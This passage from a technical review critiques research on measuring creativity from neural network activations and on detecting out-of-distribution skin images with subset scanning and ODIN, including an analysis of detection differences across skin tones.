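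Cintas and colleagues name the yes-or-no definition of creativity as a limitation and plan to ask people about novelty, surprise and value separately. They also call the volunteer study preliminary. The abstract describes a link between activations and the human perception of creativity, but the conclusion claims only that anomalous nodes can identify "the novelty aspect of creative samples", a narrower claim that the results support much better.

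Later research gives more reason to distinguish novelty from creativity. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, examined a popular test in which test takers list words as unrelated to one another as possible. Advanced language models scored lower than two baselines with no creative ability. Their alternative measures novelty only among words that suit a given context, which better separates creativity from noise.

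Statistically unusual data may not look novel to people. Chhetri, Healey and Baghbanijam (2026), in *Estimating Image Creativity*, asked 11 people to rate 45 images and found a correlation of 0.71 between novelty and creativity. But a statistical anomaly score did not track the novelty ratings, averaging 0.64 for the least novel images and 0.51 for the most novel. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) predicted the ratings better, and the researchers concluded that novelty depends on knowing what is common in everyday life. Their anomaly detector did not use subset scanning, and their normal data were the tiny photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection, so subset scanning with better normal data might do better.

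### Later measures based on model internals

More recent attempts to measure creativity from activations mostly concern language models. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity*, gave 500 creative writing prompts and dull versions of the same prompts to Llama 3 8B. They used the difference between the two sets' average activations in one layer as a "creativity direction", and a text scores highly if its activations point the same way. Creative prompts scored higher than dull ones, and dull prompts scored higher after the researchers added the direction to the model's activations.

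The second result is partly true by construction, since adding a direction to activations moves them towards it. The creative decoder has the same problem. The dull prompts also asked for stories in which nothing went wrong or nobody revealed anything interesting, so the direction may partly represent how eventful a story is. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of creativity is closely tied to creative writing.

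Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, addressed the problem of value more directly. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether it would solve a programming problem with techniques absent from human solutions. The training examples included only correct solutions that obeyed the problem's constraints, so the probes could not succeed by separating valid solutions from invalid ones. Early layers predicted creativity best. Probes trained on one model's output worked poorly on others, which suggests that a universal set of creative nodes is unlikely. *Shakespearean Sparks* (2025) also counts only correct answers, defines creativity as their diversity, and finds that the final layer does not always give the best balance between creativity and false statements.

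For images, the closest successor to the creative decoder is C3, which Han, Kwon and colleagues presented in *Enhancing Creative Generation on Stable Diffusion-based Models* (2025). C3 amplifies activations in the early and middle blocks of a diffusion model. On one fast version of Stable Diffusion, average novelty ratings rose from 2.65 to 4.12 while usability fell from 4.62 to 4.19. Han and colleagues also found that amplification produced ordinary images if the prompt did not contain the word "creative". Those images would be a useful control for a subset scan, because if the scan flagged them too, it would be detecting the amplification rather than creativity.

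Rating the parts of creativity separately can also show trade-offs that a yes-or-no question or a single score would hide. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, used activations to find weights associated with creative prompts in six language models, then strengthened those weights. They recruited 720 people to rate the results on two tasks. In the task of inventing new uses for everyday objects, originality rose by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and surprise by 0.43, but usefulness fell.

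### Tied activations and memory

Tanya Akumu, Cintas, Speakman and colleagues returned to the ArtGAN task in *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* to reduce the computation needed for the p-values. They replaced the stored background activations with a histogram for each node, which records only how many activations fall into each of a few intervals. Users also don't need to keep the original activations, which could reveal private data.

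Along with the histograms, Akumu and colleagues introduce a new way to handle ties, which are common at nodes that are usually off. If a node is off in 240 of 250 background images and also off in the test image, the standard formula gives a p-value of 1, whereas counting only the ten higher background activations would give about 0.04. Their method uses the whole range between these two values, so ties no longer push every p-value upwards. However, all activations in the same histogram interval share the same p-value range, so an extreme activation may be indistinguishable from a moderately high one.

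Despite this loss, detection power in their tests stayed about the same on the ArtGAN task and on two others, which involved adversarial attacks and invalid molecules. For an ArtGAN layer with 32,768 nodes, memory use fell by about 32%, from 834 to 570 megabytes. Computing p-values was up to four times faster, and the time no longer depended on the number of background images. Both this time and the time needed to build the histograms grow in proportion to the number of nodes. Building the histograms took about one second for 1,000 nodes and 34 seconds for the full layer. Akumu and colleagues suggest sharing histograms among groups of nodes to reduce this time.

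## Detecting skin images unlike the training data

A classifier for skin diseases can only choose among the diseases it was trained on. Its last layer, called softmax, gives each of these diseases a share, and the shares always add up to 100%. A picture of an unfamiliar disease therefore still gets a diagnosis, sometimes with a very high share. In *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn that such a system may answer confidently when it would be safer to defer to a clinician. They report that in the 2019 International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) challenge, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of images to 58.8% on a more realistic mix. Diseases missing from the training data were especially difficult.

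Images from a source or class missing from the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD). In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021), Kim, Tadesse and colleagues tried to flag these images before the classifier gives its diagnosis. A shorter version appeared at the imaging conference ISBI in 2022. The study scans images only individually, so it tests whether activations reveal unfamiliar images, but not whether grouping the images helps.

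### Two kinds of unfamiliar image

Researchers distinguish covariate shift, in which the images look different but the classes stay the same (as with a new camera), from semantic shift, in which new classes appear (as with a new disease).

Kim and colleagues further trained DenseNet-121, an image network already trained on everyday photographs, on ISIC 2019. This dataset contains 25,331 images of eight kinds of skin lesion, taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifier with its own light). They held out the two rarest kinds, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions, to serve as unseen diseases. The classifier has seven outputs rather than one for each of the six kinds that remain, possibly because they trained a separate classifier for each held-out disease.

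To test images collected under a different protocol, they used ten sets of 260 images from SD-198, which consists mostly of photographs from digital cameras and phones. SD-198 covers 198 diseases, including some, such as eczema and acne, that are not among the ISIC classes. The test therefore mixes a change in collection protocol with a change in disease, and good results on it do not show that the scan would detect images from a new dermatoscope.

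The researchers scanned eight layers: six convolutional layers, a pooling layer near the end of the network and the softmax layer. They gave each image one score per layer, and in the most successful version they added up all eight scores.

### The softmax score, ODIN and ODIN-low

The simplest baseline, the softmax score, is the highest probability that the classifier's softmax layer gives to any disease. The detector flags an image when this score is low.

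ODIN, the other baseline, tries to make this score more informative. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's confidence, then shifts the pixels slightly to increase it. This tends to help familiar images more than unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them. ODIN also divides the network's outputs z by a number τ, called the temperature, before converting them to shares:

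share of disease i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

A higher temperature makes the shares more even. The user chooses τ and the pixel shift size, ε, to maximize the softmax score's detection power.

For their variant, ODIN-low, Kim and colleagues instead looked for settings at which the softmax score fails. They chose τ = 2 and ε = 0.2, which reduced its AUC to 0.5 on both OOD cases. The perturbation size, ε, is a thousand times the 0.0002 they used for ODIN on unseen diseases. They intended the perturbation to help the scan in the network's early layers, while accepting worse results in the last one. Their algorithm perturbs the background images as well as the test images, so the scan does not simply detect the perturbation.

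### One setting for each shift

The AUCs below, like the others in this section, are in percent, so 50 is guessing.

| Method | New protocol | Dermatofibroma | Vascular lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 74.4 | 80.9 | 73.2 |
| ODIN | 74.5 | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| Scan of softmax layer | 68.2 | 80.8 | 70.8 |
| Scan of first convolutional layer | 41.6 | 50.9 | 62.5 |
| Same layer with ODIN-low | 85.4 | 47.6 | 39.8 |
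| All layers summed, with ODIN-low | 91.0 | 47.6 | 40.4 |

On the new protocol, the summed scan is far better than either baseline. Most of the improvement seems to come from the perturbation, which more than doubles the AUC of the first convolutional layer. Kim and colleagues do not report a sum without ODIN-low, so it is less certain how much adding up the layers helps.

The same setting does no better than chance on unseen diseases. In the conference version, Kim and colleagues suggest that the perturbation blurs the features that distinguish one disease from another. The choice of layers probably matters too. Early layers respond mainly to simple properties such as colour and edges, which change with the camera. Two diseases photographed the same way may differ only in patterns that later layers detect.

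A user therefore has to know which shift to expect. A hospital knows when it buys a new camera, but it can't predict when a patient with a rare disease will arrive. If either could happen, the plain softmax score is the safest choice in the table, because its AUC never falls below 73.2. Running two detectors together would cover both cases but raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of familiar images, together they could flag up to 10%.

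The failures look milder on the study's other measure, the maximum F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The summed scan has an F1 of 65.9 on dermatofibroma, but if about half the test images were dermatofibromas, a detector could get roughly that score by flagging every image.

### Was there no prior knowledge?

Kim and colleagues state that their approach needs no prior knowledge of the OOD samples. This is true of the classifier's training and of the basic scan, which uses only familiar images as background, but not of ODIN-low. The researchers needed labelled examples of both OOD cases to find settings at which the softmax score has an AUC of 0.5 on each.

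The comparison with ODIN was also uneven, because the researchers chose ODIN's settings for each test using only the other kind of shift, while ODIN-low had already used both. For the new protocol, this set the size of ODIN's pixel changes to zero, so ODIN only changed the temperature and performed almost the same as the plain softmax score.

The resulting advantage may be modest, because the researchers tuned ODIN-low to defeat the softmax score, not to maximize the scan's AUC. Testing the same settings on a third collection of images would show whether they transfer. The scans without ODIN-low best support the claim of no prior knowledge, but none of those reported has a higher AUC than the softmax score on any of the three tests.

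The preprint says that the approach outperformed existing detectors on the new protocol, whereas the later conference abstract calls the results "competitive". For unseen diseases, only the scan of the softmax layer gave competitive results.

### Skin tone

Most public collections of skin images contain few pictures of dark skin. To see whether this affects OOD detection, Kim and colleagues estimated skin tone from the healthy skin in each picture, using its average lightness L and yellowness b:

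angle = arctan((L − 50)/b) × 180/π

They classed angles above 41° as light, those from 28° to 41° as intermediate and those below 28° as dark. Poor lighting can make skin appear darker in a photograph, which is a particular problem for SD-198 because its lighting varies. Broad groups may also hide differences. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) reports that splitting three skin-tone groups into six increased one classifier's largest gap in true-positive rate between groups from 26.0 to 35.3 percentage points.

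The preprint compares six detection methods on the three test sets. In 13 of the 18 comparisons, AUC was highest for OOD images of dark skin. The table shows two of the six methods.

| Test set | Method | Light | Intermediate | Dark | Dark images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New protocol | Softmax score | 75.8 | 73.7 | 73.2 | 326 |
| New protocol | Summed scan, ODIN-low | 89.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 326 |
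| Dermatofibroma | Softmax score | 81.0 | 80.7 | 74.9 | 10 |
| Dermatofibroma | Summed scan, ODIN-low | 45.1 | 51.8 | 56.2 | 10 |
| Vascular lesions | Softmax score | 72.1 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 9 |
| Vascular lesions | Summed scan, ODIN-low | 38.4 | 40.0 | 78.7 | 9 |

Ten of the 13 results come from the two disease groups, which had only 10 and 9 images of dark skin. With ten images, an AUC near 50 has a standard error of about nine points, so the difference on dermatofibroma could easily be chance. The gap of about 40 points on vascular lesions is harder to attribute to chance, but the nine images could share a camera, a clinic or even a patient. The ten results are also not independent, because every method scored the same 19 images.

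SD-198 has many more images of dark skin, but these ranked highest in only three of six comparisons, never by more than half a point over the next group. However, the perturbed scans detected them more readily than images of light skin, by three to four points. The evidence for a general bias towards flagging dark skin is therefore weak, but enough to justify a larger study.

Kim and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The classifier was trained on few images of dark skin, so its activations for them may be unusual, or skin diseases may look different on dark skin. They leave identifying the cause to future work.

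The study does not report how often the detector flags familiar diseases on dark skin, and the effect on patients depends on that rate. Flagging an unfamiliar disease protects the patient from a confident wrong answer. But if dark skin itself raises the score, dark-skinned patients with common conditions will also lose the automated result and have to wait for a specialist. The wait could be long in countries with fewer than one dermatologist per 100,000 people, a shortage that Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, describe as common in poorer countries.

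Some extra caution may be justified. Tjiu and Lu pooled studies of diagnostic systems and found an AUC of 89 on lighter skin and 82 on darker skin, so withholding an answer would sometimes prevent a mistake. But *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that withholding answers can widen gaps in accuracy between groups even as average accuracy improves. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes this to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups. A clinic should therefore measure false alarms, missed OOD images and waiting times separately for each skin tone.

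### Activation-based detection in 2025 and 2026

Later medical studies support the use of activations, and several also find that performance depends on the kind of shift. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 methods on tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. On the OOD images closest to the training data, the softmax score had an average AUC of 53.2 and ODIN 54.2. The best method, which combines evidence from many layers, reached 96.1. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations are from the average for each known class, relative to how much they normally vary.

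Gutbrod and colleagues caution that this result could mislead. The method did very well when the scanner changed, but much worse on slides from the same scanner and institution that differed only in cell type. It also needed OOD examples to set each layer's weight. The summed scan of skin images has the same weakness, though the two methods calculate their scores differently.

Using several layers can still help. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a detector that combines five stages of a network. It reached an AUC of 93.8 on the MedMNIST collection, compared with 88.1 for the best of ten existing methods.

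Even among skin images, detection performance depends on what makes an image unusual. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on pictures without ink marks or colour charts, then tested 40 detection methods on pictures that contained one or the other. Most methods detected red marks, which resemble skin lesions, more easily than black or green ones. The difference averaged 7.1 points for methods based on hidden layers and 1.5 for those based on the network's final layers.

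Their analysis suggests this is because colour changes tend to shift activations in directions that already vary a lot among normal images, and methods such as the Mahalanobis distance give those directions less weight. Subset scanning may have a similar weakness, because a node whose background activations vary widely needs a larger change to produce a small p-value. Ignoring the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods, but the researchers needed OOD images to find those directions.

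Detection also depends on how the classifier was trained. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, used dermatoscope images from ISIC as the familiar data and smartphone photographs from another collection as the OOD data, a shift much like the one to SD-198. Five distance-based scores had an average AUC of 82.8 in an ordinary network, but about 41 in networks trained to hide which collection an image came from, a technique meant to help a classifier work on both.

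Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples could tell the two sources apart with AUCs of 72 to 81, so the information was still there. Tran does not attribute the whole difference to the training method, because there was only one ordinary network and it had a different architecture. Even so, a detector that works on one skin classifier may fail on another.

Choosing settings without OOD examples is still difficult. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that only a few features are useful for detecting a given shift, and that a model typically cannot identify them from familiar data alone. It also points out that unusual activations are not the same as an unfamiliar source. But *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses only familiar images to choose its settings, and still reports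 better results than competing methods on a dermatology dataset.

Another option is to learn from unlabelled images collected after deployment. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2025), by Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, presents such a method for satellite images, called TARDIS. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse was also the second author of the skin study. TARDIS groups the activations of familiar and new images into clusters, provisionally labels new images as OOD if their cluster contains few familiar ones, and trains a simple classifier on these labels. Like a group-based scan, it uses many images at once, but the resulting classifier can then assess a single image.

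Ekim and colleagues tested TARDIS on the two kinds of shift separately. Its individual results average an AUC of about 95 for changes such as a new region or type of disaster, and 88 for unseen types of land. Their comparison table lists higher averages for TARDIS, 98 and 95, with no explanation of the difference. The same table lists the softmax score at 92 and 90, so it is uncertain whether TARDIS does better on unseen classes. For one unseen class, highways, TARDIS had an AUC of 56, and even a version trained with the true labels reached only 63.

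Neither Gutbrod and colleagues nor Anthony and colleagues included subset scanning in their comparisons, so how well it performs against current medical detectors is unknown. The two baselines in the skin study are weak by 2026 standards.
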